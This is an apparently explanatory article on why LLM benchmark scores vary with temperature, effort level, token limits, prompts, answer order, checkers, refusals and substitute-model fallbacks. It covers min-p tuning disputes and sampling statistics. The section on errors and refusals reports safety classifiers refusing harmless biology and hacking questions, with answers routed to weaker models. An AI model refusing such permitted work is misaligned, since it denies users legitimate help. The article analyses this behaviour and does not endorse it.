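Four of the other models were trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each on different data, but they were not evaluated with the same settings. The OpenThinker-32B and Bespoke-Stratos-32B teams sampled at temperature 0.7, while the s1.1-32B and LIMO teams used greedy decoding. Each team wanted to know how much its data helped, but a gap between a sampled score and a greedy one also includes the effect of the settings.

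Polaris-4B has a suggested temperature of 1.4, well outside this range. Its developers, who made that suggestion, trained it from Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Wu and colleagues used 1.4 when they ran Polaris-4B on AIME 2025, more than twice the 0.6 they treated as the default for the Qwen3 models.

### One setting for every model

Using the same decoding settings for every model takes little work and leaves little room for favouritism, because nobody can choose a better temperature for one model than for another. It suits experiments that are not about decoding. Hochlehnert and colleagues, for example, used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9 for all nine models when they measured how much scores vary with the seed and the hardware, so decoding settings did not differ between the models.

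The trouble is that the same temperature doesn't mean the same amount of randomness in two models, because models differ in how large their token scores are. Suppose model B gives every token exactly twice the score that model A gives it. Then

$$P_B(j;T)=\frac{\exp(2u_j/T)}{\sum_m\exp(2u_m/T)}=P_A(j;T/2)$$

so B at a temperature of 1 behaves like A at 0.5. If A's probabilities for three tokens are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $T=1$, B's are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and B needs $T=2$ to match A. Real models don't differ by one neat factor, but further training can make a model more or less sure of its next token. Reinforcement learning often makes it surer, which may be why Polaris-4B's developers suggest such a high temperature.

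The tester's choice of temperature can also change which model scores higher. Suppose one model scores 60% at temperatures of both 0.6 and 1.0, while another scores 62% at 0.6 and 57% at 1.0. The second model wins at 0.6 and loses at 1.0. A common temperature is safest when it falls in a range where every model's score stays nearly flat, and a tester can find that range only by testing each model at several temperatures.

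### The developer's recommended setting

Most developers of open models publish a recommended temperature and top-p, often in a small file that comes with the model. Using those values is sensible for most tests of open models because it roughly matches how users will run the model, keeps the tester from choosing settings after seeing results, and doesn't require a sweep.

Using the developer's recommended settings doesn't always work. Some developers don't recommend any, and others recommend different values for different uses. For example, Qwen3's developers suggest a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 with thinking on, but 0.7 and 0.8 with it off, so a tester who uses the wrong pair isn't following the recommendation. When one model is derived from another, the original model's recommended settings may no longer suit it.

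Leaving the settings blank may not give the recommended ones. vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, reads the developer's file by default, but other programs use their own defaults.

A developer may also have picked the recommended values by comparing scores on the same public benchmarks that a tester will use. This is a smaller problem than it looks, because if the best setting won partly through lucky samples, a tester who draws new samples won't get the same advantage. The setting could still happen to suit those particular problems, though.

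### Tuning the setting for each model

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the temperature at which each model performs best and comparing the models at those settings. They argue that this is fairer, because if a model that needs a high temperature is run at a low one, its score reflects the tester's choice more than the model's ability. In their sweeps, a low temperature gave steadier scores but reduced accuracy, so drawing more samples is a better way to steady the estimate.

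Reporting the best of many noisy scores gives a result that is too high on average. Suppose a model has the same true accuracy at eleven temperatures, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and each measured score has a standard error of 6 points, which is plausible for a single run on AIME. The highest of the eleven scores will probably be above the true accuracy, and it will differ from the others only by chance.

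If $m$ settings have equal accuracy and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score is on average $d_m\sigma$ too high, where $d_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ standard normal draws. For eleven settings, $d_m$ is about 1.59, so an error of about 6 points makes the best score about 9.5 points too high on average. With 64 samples per problem, the error falls to 0.75 points and the best score is only about 1.2 points too high.

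| Settings tried | Inflation with 6 points of noise | With 1.9 points (10 samples per problem) | With 0.75 points (64 samples per problem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 11 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 121 (11 temperatures × 11 top-p values) | 15.4 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten samples per problem for a reliable estimate. Even with ten, a tester who tries eleven equally good temperatures and reports the best result would add about 3 points to the score.

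When the settings differ in true accuracy, the inflation is smaller, but the tester may choose the wrong one. Suppose the true accuracy is 50% at one temperature and 45% at another, again with 6 points of noise. The worse temperature scores higher about 28% of the time. On average, the tester reports about 51.5%, while the chosen setting's true accuracy is about 48.6%. With 0.75 points of noise, the tester almost never picks the worse temperature.

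Unequal tuning distorts comparisons the most. If researchers try eleven temperatures for their own method and run the older method once at its default, then with 6 points of noise the new method will appear about 9.5 points better, even if the two are identical. Trying two settings for the older method only reduces the false gap to about 6 points.

Giving both methods eleven tries cancels the inflation on average only if their scores are equally noisy. If the noise were 3 points for a model that solves nearly every problem and 6 for one that solves half of them, eleven tries each would still favour the noisier model by nearly 5 points.

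To compare models fairly, the tester can tune each one with the same number of settings and samples, using problems that are not in the final test. For example, the tester could choose each model's temperature on AIME 2024, then run AIME 2025 once at that temperature with as many samples as the budget allows. The noise in the 2025 scores is independent of the noise that influenced the choice, so the final score is not inflated. If the tuning picked a poor temperature, the score will be lower than the model's best, but it will still be an unbiased estimate of accuracy at that temperature.

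A less demanding approach is to choose the temperature on the test problems, discard those samples, and draw new ones at the chosen setting. This removes the inflation from random sampling, but not the advantage of fitting the temperature to those particular problems. That advantage could matter on a benchmark of 30 problems, where Wu and colleagues found that the best temperature varies from problem to problem.

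Tuning also requires many samples: testing eleven temperatures with ten samples on each of 30 problems takes 3,300 outputs per model, many of them tens of thousands of tokens long. If a model's average accuracy is flat across the usual range, tuning gains almost nothing over the recommended setting. It is worthwhile when a model has no recommended setting, when its training has probably changed the best temperature, or when the claim is that one method beats another at its best.

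### The dispute over min-p

Unequal tuning is at the centre of a public dispute over min-p, a sampling rule introduced in *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen et al., 2024). Min-p keeps a token only if its probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.2 and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.12, so the third token is removed. If the distribution is flatter and the most likely token has a probability of only 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.04 and more alternatives remain.

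Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p produced better and more varied text than established rules such as top-p, especially at high temperatures. They supported this with benchmark scores, human ratings, ratings by language models and data on its adoption by programmers. ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch re-examined all four kinds of evidence in *Turning Down the Heat* (2025) and rejected the conclusion. They reran the benchmarks over a wide range of settings and found that min-p had no advantage when they tried the same number of settings for each rule. They also argued that the original analysis of the human ratings omitted data and misused statistical tests. Nguyen and colleagues ran a new human evaluation in response, which the critics read as further evidence that min-p was no better. Nguyen and colleagues also removed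 the original adoption figures, which did not hold up.

The benchmark part of the critique follows from the arithmetic above. Plain sampling has one number to tune, the temperature, while min-p has two. Trying six min-p fractions at each of eleven temperatures means testing 66 settings for min-p and 11 for plain sampling. If all the settings were equally good and each score had 1 point of noise, min-p's best score would be about 0.8 points higher just because more settings were tried. With 6 points of noise, it would be about 4.6 points higher.

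The critique is strong evidence against a general advantage for min-p. It does not rule out a narrower benefit at very high temperatures, where La Rosa found that rules of this kind help fragile models. At ordinary temperatures they made little difference, so a tester has no strong reason to replace top-p with min-p when measuring pass@1.

### Interfaces that fix the settings

Most people use the strongest commercial models through an API that the vendor controls, and vendors have been removing the decoding settings from it. In September 2024, OpenAI fixed temperature and top-p at 1 for its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Its rules have since varied by model, so testers have to check the rule for the exact OpenAI model they are testing. GPT-5.2, for instance, accepted a temperature only when the user had switched reasoning off.

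When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it strongly recommended keeping the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse results on hard mathematics and reasoning tasks. This warning matches the behaviour of the open reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested.

By July 2026, Google's interface had begun to ignore temperature, top-p and top-k (a limit on the number of tokens the sampler may choose from), starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google applies this to all later Gemini models and plans to reject requests that set them in future generations. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* again tells developers to remove all three.

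Starting with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic's Opus models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. The restriction now extends to its smallest and largest models. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can reject the same three settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. For Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic tells developers to leave them out in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

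Amazon's cloud service, AWS, also sells access to Claude. According to its *Claude Fable 5.1*, the temperature must be 1.0 or unset and top-p must be 0.99 or unset. These values leave the model's probabilities almost unchanged.

What happens to a request that asks for a temperature of 0 depends on where the tester sends it.

| Interface and model | Result of asking for T = 0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models | the request fails |
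| AWS, Claude Fable 5.1 | not allowed, since only 1.0 is accepted |
| OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 | the request runs and the setting has no effect |
| Google, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | the request runs and the setting has no effect |

Silently ignoring a setting is worse than returning an error, which is annoying but alerts the tester at once. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many vendors' models, states in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that it ignores the three settings for Opus 4.7. A test script that sends a temperature of 0 to Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter will finish normally, and its log will record a temperature that the model never used. The tester may then publish a sampled score as a greedy one and give the wrong explanation for differences between runs.

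A score from one of these models reflects the vendor's default settings. Nobody outside the company can measure how the model performs at another temperature, or find out whether a rival's lead comes partly from a better default. The default may also cover more than temperature and top-p. Anthropic adds a hidden statistical watermark to text from some models, and text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack it if the user changes the sampling settings. This suggests that the watermark depends on how the software picks tokens, though Anthropic's notes don't describe any effect on accuracy.

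Locked settings stop testers from inflating a score by trying eleven temperatures, but they also make new scores harder to compare with old ones. A team that ran every earlier Claude model at a temperature of 0 can't do the same with Opus 4.7, so a change in scores could come from the new model or the new temperature. The team can solve this by rerunning the most recent older model at its default temperature, while the vendor still offers it, and starting a new series from there.

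### Reasoning effort takes the place of temperature

Users of locked models can still change the score by setting the reasoning effort, which controls how much working the model does before it answers. Anthropic has five levels for its largest models (low, medium, high, xhigh and max). Google calls its version the thinking level, and Gemini 3.8 Flash has three.

Anthropic warns that max effort can bring diminishing returns on demanding tasks and cause overthinking on simple ones. The best effort level therefore depends on the benchmark, as the best temperature did for open models.

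A tester who doesn't choose a level gets the vendor's default, which varies between models. The table combines figures from Google's guides and two Anthropic documents: *Claude Fable 5.1*, which lists the company's current models, and *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

| Model | Default effort or thinking level |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high |
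| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | high |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | medium |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | minimal |

A script that sends only a model name and a problem runs different Claude models under different settings. Opus 4.8 doesn't think before answering unless the user asks it to. Opus 5 thinks by default, at high effort. Opus 5.5 always thinks, but its default effort is medium, and Fable 5.2 returns the default to high. Anthropic notes that a request without an effort level still succeeds after the switch from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, so the change shows up only in costs, speeds and results.

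The script's four scores reflect differences in effort level as well as differences between the models. A drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 might reflect only Opus 5.5's lower default effort. Setting the effort level explicitly in every request and publishing it with the score fixes this.

Using the same effort level for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because a level can mean different amounts of work on different models. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at xhigh and max, and advises developers to test the levels again instead of carrying one over. It gave the same advice for the move from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, after changing how many tokens each level allocates. "High" is even less comparable between vendors. Publishing the average number of output tokens, or the cost, beside the level helps readers see how much work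 each model did.

The default effort level can also depend on the product. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it raised the default in Claude Code, its coding tool, to xhigh. Scores from Claude Code and the plain interface may therefore come from different effort levels, even if neither tester changed the setting.

All four policies apply to effort, with the same strengths and weaknesses. A tester who runs five levels and reports the best one is again picking the highest of several noisy scores. With 6 points of noise and no real difference between the levels, the reported score would be about 7 points too high. The inflation is usually smaller because effort tends to change accuracy, so fewer levels have a realistic chance of scoring highest. The remedy is still to choose the level on separate problems and give each model the same number of tries.

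Vendors' own comparisons can mix effort levels. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 at xhigh effort and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. The entries for Opus 5.5 (45.5%) and GPT-6 Astra (42.8%) have no label. The 8-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon therefore compares models at differently named levels from different vendors. If the labels mark the level at which each model did best, each labelled score is also the highest of several results, which inflates it by an amount that depends on the number of samples behind it.

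## Token limits, prompts, problem versions and answer checking

Two testers can run the same model at the same temperature and effort level and still publish scores several points apart if they use different token limits, different copies of the problems or different rules for marking answers. Averaging over more samples reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove these differences, because a token limit that is too short or a checker that is too strict lowers the score on every run.

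### Token limits

A tester sets a maximum number of output tokens for each request. Generation stops when a sample reaches the limit, and a sample with no answer by then counts as wrong. A reasoning model gives its answer last, so a limit that suits an ordinary model can cut off its output before the answer. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, this usually happens because the tester copies the limit from an evaluation of a non-reasoning model and never checks how many outputs hit it.

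Lowering the token limit can greatly reduce accuracy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cut the limit for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048. Average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of outputs hit the limit, including nearly all of those on AIME and AMC problems. Accuracy fell less on MATH-500 because many of its problems have short solutions. The same paper trained two versions of the model to write about 2,000 tokens, and they scored 61.0% and 62.3%, so 2,000 tokens was enough once the model had learned to be brief.

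A short token limit also distorts comparisons. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports 78.9% for Phi-4, which averaged 379 tokens per answer, and 72.2% for Phi-4-reasoning, which averaged 6,066. Under a limit of 1,024 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning dropped to 53.5%. Non-reasoning models stayed fairly stable under such limits, so the gap between the two models would grow from about 7 points to about 25.

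*The Coupling Tax* (2026) defines the truncation rate, $\rho$, as the share of outputs that would run past the limit. If finished outputs are correct with probability $a_f$ and cut-off ones with probability $a_c$, then

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-\rho)\,a_f+\rho\,a_c$$

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a limit of 512 tokens gave $a_f$ = 99.0% and $a_c$ = 31.8%. Some cut-off outputs were marked correct because the testers' software could recover an answer from incomplete working. At 128 tokens, almost no cut-off output contained an answer to recover.

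The formula gives a quick test of whether the limit matters. Suppose 20% of outputs hit the limit and all of them fail, while 90% of the rest pass. The score is 72%. If the cut-off outputs would have passed as often as the others, a longer limit would raise the score to 90%, a gain of 18 points, which equals $\rho\,(a_f-a_c)$. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the same product to audit its results and flags any value of 4 points or more. On one of its test sets, Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit the limit in 95.7% of trials, and the pass rate in those trials was 31 points lower than in the rest, so the product was about 30 points. Raising the limit to 24,287 tokens cut the truncation rate to 8.1% and the product to about 2 points.

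The product usually overstates the loss, because outputs that run long tend to be attempts at hard problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer outputs, especially those beyond 10,000 tokens, were more often wrong even when they finished. If only half of the cut-off outputs in the example above would have passed, the longer limit would raise the score to 82%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also varied the token limit for several small reasoning models on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. Shorter limits lowered accuracy by amounts that depended on the model and benchmark. Most of the published AIME scores they tabulated used a limit of 32,768 tokens, but the Oat-Zero models used 3,000 and LIMR 3,072. Those models were built on Qwen2.5-Math, for which Hochlehnert and colleagues set a limit of 4,096, so a short limit is not always a mistake.

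A high token limit adds little to token use when outputs stop on their own. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no correct answers wrong. In a separate test on 1,319 questions, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 corrected no answers and made one correct answer wrong, and average use rose by 2.9 tokens.

The right token limit depends on the benchmark. *DiffAdapt* (2025) first ran each model with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and then set the limit near the longest output. For Qwen3-4B, that was about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024. A later test with more samples may produce a longer output, so it is safer to leave some room above the longest one. The limit should also account for the effort level. Anthropic advises developers to leave room for Opus 5.5's extra thinking.

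Temperature and the token limit also interact. Raising the limit can let unfinished reasoning finish, but a sample stuck in a loop will reach any limit and only use more tokens. With a tight limit, a temperature sweep partly measures which temperature produces the shortest outputs. Publishing the share of samples that hit the limit at each temperature lets readers see this effect.

### Problem versions and prompts

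Copies of AIME differ in how they treat the contest's figures. Some include each figure as drawing code, some drop figures that aren't needed for the solution, and one has no figures. For example, in one copy, a 2024 problem about circles packed along the side of a triangle ends with code that draws the triangle and circles, but another copy omits the code.

In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of such details. They ran 20 open reasoning models, including four R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with 64 samples per problem. Scores differed by up to 3.9 points between copies of AIME, and models usually scored higher when the figures were included.

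The largest gap, for the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on AIME 2025, is probably partly luck. The model scored 56.6% on the copy with figures, but Sun and colleagues later estimated its score at 53.9% from about 90 runs. The general pattern is more convincing than that one number, since several other models also shifted by 2 to 4 points.

They also moved the instruction to think step by step and put the final answer in a box from after the question to before it. This changed the four R1-Distill models' AIME scores by at most 2 points, and the largest change among all 20 models was 3.0. Most of this could be noise, because with 64 samples on each of 30 problems, two scores for the same setup typically differ by about a point, and the largest of 20 such differences would often exceed 2.

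Sun and colleagues judged that the noise was smaller, because rerunning an identical setup usually changed the score by no more than 0.1 points. Scores from independent random samples would rarely agree that closely, so the reruns probably repeated many of the same random draws.

The chat template, a set of markers that show the model where the user's message ends and its reply begins, matters more than the position of the instruction. Developers train their models on one particular format. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared a mathematics prompt inside the template, the bare question inside the template, and the bare question with no template. Models trained to follow instructions did best with the mathematics prompt inside the template and consistently worse without a template. Base models, which have not had that training, may do better with no prompt at all.

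The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, though, because the templates printed in the paper also differ in how they open and close the model's thinking section. That difference could change how much reasoning the model writes. The safest choice is the developer's own template, plus one published instruction that states the answer format the checker expects.

### The order of multiple-choice options

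GPQA supplies a correct answer and three wrong ones for each question but doesn't fix their order. Some evaluation programs always put the correct answer as option A. Sun and colleagues used that arrangement as their baseline and changed it in two ways.

First, they kept the correct answer at the top of the list but changed its letter, for example by labeling the options B, A, C, D. This shifted the 20 models' scores by 5 to 16 points. Then they kept the letters in the usual order and moved the correct answer to B, C or D. This shifted scores by 1 to 12 points, and by more than 5 points for 12 of the models. These effects are too large to be noise, because an average of 64 runs on 198 questions is accurate to within about half a point.

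Scores were consistently higher in the baseline, where the correct answer was always at A, than when the answer was in a later position. Most models also scored below the baseline when the answer's position was random. Sun and colleagues suggest that random placement may make models less stable. A simpler explanation is that the baseline was too high, because always putting the answer at A raises the score of any model that leans towards the first option. DeepSeek's published GPQA scores for the four R1-Distill models are 2 to 7 points below the baseline, which fits this explanation, although other settings may have differed too.

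A small calculation shows how the bias works. Suppose a model knows the answer to 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest, and that 40% of its guesses are A. If the correct answer is always A, the model scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 64%. If the correct answer is equally likely to be in each position, a guess is right a quarter of the time however the guesses are spread:

$$\tfrac14 q_A+\tfrac14 q_B+\tfrac14 q_C+\tfrac14 q_D=\tfrac14$$

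Here $q_A$ is the share of guesses that are A, and so on. The score is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 55%.

A fair order is random, with all 24 arrangements of the four options equally likely for every question and the letters A to D added after the shuffle. The tester should save the orders and use them for every model. After one shuffle, the number of correct answers in each position still varies by chance. For example, A is correct for about 50 of the 198 questions, give or take 6. With several samples per question, the tester can remove this variation by rotating the options so that the correct answer appears equally often in each position, which is 16 times per position with 64 samples.

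### Checking the answers

A mathematics checker has to find the final answer and determine whether it matches the reference, and it can fail at either step. A checker that takes the last number in the output may credit a cut-off sample that happened to stop at the right value. A checker that compares text exactly will reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2, and 73 when the contest's answer sheet has 073. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend software that parses the answer and the reference as mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal.

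Suppose a checker rejects a share $m$ of correct samples and accepts a share $w$ of wrong ones. A model with a true pass@1 of $p$ will then score

$$p(1-m)+(1-p)\,w$$

on average. With $m=0$ and $w=0.1$, a 60% model scores 64% and a 30% model scores 37%, so their gap shrinks from 30 points to 27. It is worse when the error rates differ between models. If only one model writes its answers in a form the checker can't read, the checker lowers that model's score alone and can reverse the ranking.

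Evaluation programs bundle a prompt, a way of running the model and an answer checker, so switching programs can change all three. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared lighteval and evalchemy on AIME 2024. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with both, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. Each score covers three runs, or 90 answers in total, so S1.1-7B got 20 right with lighteval and 16 with evalchemy, a difference that could easily be chance.

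Code checkers have a different weakness, since a wrong program passes if no test exposes its mistake. In 2023, the EvalPlus project extended HumanEval's tests about 80-fold and found that models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. Later benchmarks test more heavily. LiveCodeBench, for example, runs each program on hidden inputs, many of them generated for the benchmark. It also enforces a time limit, which fails correct but inefficient programs, though on a slow test machine it can fail efficient ones too. More tests help only if they are correct, and some in SWE-bench Verified were faulty.

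### Errors, refusals and substitute models

Some requests fail because the vendor's server is overloaded or the tester has exceeded a rate limit. These failures have nothing to do with the model, so the tester should send the same request again.

Timeouts need more care because long outputs are more likely to hit them. Suppose half of a model's samples are short and pass 80% of the time, while the other half are long and pass 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 55%. If every long sample times out and the script retries until something comes back, the score will be 80%. The timeout should be long enough for the longest permitted output, plus any delay from vendors' safety checks. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that these checks can delay a response or prevent it from appearing.

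Refusals are easy to miss. Recent Claude models have safety classifiers, separate programs that can decline requests about subjects such as hacking or biology, even when the request is harmless. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a declined request returns a normal response, often with no text, and a field that gives the reason for stopping. A model can also refuse in ordinary prose, which leaves no such field. Inspect, an evaluation program from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), normally scores a refused sample as zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* notes that this zero looks the same as a real failure and describes an option that raises an error instead.

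Another model may also answer in place of the one the tester requested. On Anthropic's API this happens only if the request asks for a fallback, but in Claude Code it happened automatically with Claude Fable 5. The deeplearning.ai article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch to Claude Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find which model had produced each answer. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which monitors send suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2.

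The evaluation company Vals AI published scores for two Claude models with fallback answers included and with those tasks counted as failures.

| Model and benchmark | Fallback answers included | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.2% | 55.6% |
| Fable 5, Vals Index (the company's overall score) | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 85.0% | 79.0% |
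| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.9% | 10.7% |

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model often refused questions related to biology and hacking. On SRE Bench, Vals AI found that 195 of 262 tasks involved a fallback. The overall index barely changed, so an average over many benchmarks can hide a very large effect on one of them.

The 37.6-point GPQA gap is the share of samples that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. If Opus 4.8 answered about 90% of the refused questions correctly, Fable 5 refused about 42% of the questions and solved about 95% of the rest, a rate that neither published score measures.

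Other evaluators made different choices. Artificial Analysis (2026) included fallback answers, which it recorded in about 8% of tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, also compared models on only the tasks that Fable 5 completed without fallback. This separates Fable 5's results from the fallback model's, but it drops the refused tasks, which cluster in particular subjects, so the result no longer covers the whole benchmark.

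After a fallback, Anthropic's API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the substitute model for about an hour, provided they also allow fallbacks. The API identifies a conversation by its opening text, which repeated samples of one problem share, so a single refusal could send the samples that follow to the substitute model too. In a long agent task, one flagged step can result in the weaker model doing the rest of the work.

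A pass@1 score is meant to describe one particular model, which suggests the following rules. The tester should fix them before seeing any results.

| What comes back | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Rate-limit or server error | not an attempt; send the same request again |
| Output stopped at the token limit | scored as it stands, usually a failure; publish how often it happens |
| Refusal by a classifier or by the model | a failure; publish the refusal rate |
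| Answer from a substitute model | a failure for the model under test; turn fallbacks off to avoid it |

The classifiers that filter a model's requests can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its June launch and re-released it with a new cybersecurity classifier that sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5's pass@1 on APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss came from tasks on diagnosing faults in running systems, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On Mercor's professional-services tasks, the two versions scored 43.6% and 43.3%. A score for a model behind such a filter therefore needs the test date as well as the model's name.

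## How many samples each problem needs

Two runs with the same decoding settings, prompt and checker can still give different scores because of sampling noise. Averaging more samples per problem reduces this noise at a predictable rate, but it does not reduce the uncertainty about whether the benchmark's problems are typical of the skill it is supposed to measure.

### The noise in one run

Take a problem with success probability $p_i$. One sample scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so its average score is $p_i$. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean. A pass is $1-p_i$ above the mean and a failure is $p_i$ below it, so the variance is

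$$p_i(1-p_i)^2+(1-p_i)\,p_i^2=p_i(1-p_i)$$

A single-run score adds up $N$ of these results and divides by $N$. If the samples are independent, their variances add, and dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$. Averaging $n$ samples per problem divides the variance by $n$ as well. The standard error, the typical distance between a score and the pass@1 it estimates, is the square root:

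$$\text{standard error of avg@}n=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{n}}$$

Suppose a model is tested on a contest the size of AIME, with 15 problems it nearly always solves, 9 it solves half the time and 6 it almost never solves.

| Problems | Success probability | Expected number solved | Variance per problem | Variance from the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.95 | 14.25 | 0.0475 | 0.71 |
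| 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0475 | 0.29 |
| All 30 | | 19.05 | | 3.25 |

Pass@1 is 19.05 out of 30, or 63.5%. The standard error of a single run is the square root of 3.25, about 1.8 problems, or 6.0 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, so four samples per problem bring it to 3.0 points, 16 to 1.5, and 64 to 0.75.

The nine middle problems produce 69% of the variance, although they are 30% of the benchmark. A problem the model solves half the time adds about five times as much variance as one it solves 5% or 95% of the time, and a problem it always or never solves adds none.

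A reader who knows only the average score can still put a ceiling on the noise. For a given pass@1, written $\bar p$, the sum of the variances is largest when every problem has the same success probability, which gives a single-run standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{N}}$$

With one sample per problem, a score of 63.5% on 30 problems has a standard error of at most 8.8 points. This ceiling is highest at a score of 50%, where it is 9.1 points for AIME, 3.6 for GPQA Diamond and 2.2 for MATH-500. It falls towards zero as the score nears 0% or 100%, because such scores leave room for very few problems that the model solves only sometimes. On AIME it is 5.5 points at a score of 90% and 3.1 at 97%.

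### The uncertainty from the choice of problems

The formula for the standard error treats the 30 problems as fixed. That is right for a tester who wants to know how well a model does on AIME 2025. A tester who wants to know how well it does on contest mathematics in general has to consider that another 30 problems would have had other success probabilities. If the problems are like a random draw from a large pool, this adds a variance of about

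$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

In the example it comes to 6.4 points. The number of samples, $n$, doesn't appear in the formula, so more samples can't reduce it.

The two variances add up to the ceiling, whatever the mix of problems, because

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)+\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2=N\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

In the example, the two sums are 3.25 and 3.71, which add up to 30 × 0.635 × 0.365 = 6.95, apart from rounding. The binomial formula, which treats a score as 30 flips of one biased coin, therefore gives the total uncertainty of a single run but overstates the noise between reruns on the same problems.

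| Samples per problem | Sampling noise | Choice of problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 6.4 | 6.5 |

For a claim about general skill, almost all of the benefit of repeated sampling comes from the first few samples per problem. After that, adding problems reduces uncertainty far more than adding samples. Using 1,920 outputs to draw 64 samples for each of 30 problems leaves a total uncertainty of 6.5 points, while drawing one sample for each of 1,920 similar problems would leave 1.1.

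Greedy decoding has no sampling noise in principle, but a greedy score of 63.5% on 30 problems still has an uncertainty of 8.8 points as a measure of general skill. All of that uncertainty comes from the choice of problems.

In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter reasoning models and several rivals on every AIME from 1983 to 2025. Scores varied widely by year, and most models did much worse on the 1994 and 2025 contests. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 52.3% for R1-Distill-7B on AIME 2024 and 39.0% on AIME 2025, averaging ten runs on each. Sampling noise of about 2 points in each average can't explain the 13-point gap. The 2025 problems may have been harder for the model, or it may have seen some of the 2024 problems in training, and drawing more samples would not correct for either.

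When two models answer the same problems, much of this second uncertainty cancels, because a hard set of problems lowers both scores. The tests for comparing models, described later, use this.

### Measured spread on mathematics

In theory, run-to-run standard deviations on AIME should be below the ceiling. Abdin and colleagues ran each model 50 times on AIME 2025, which is enough to check this. The last column shows the ceiling for each model's average score.

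| Model | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 63.1% | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 78.0% | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.4% | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 51.5% | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| o1 | 71.4% | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 82.5% | 4.9 | 6.9 |
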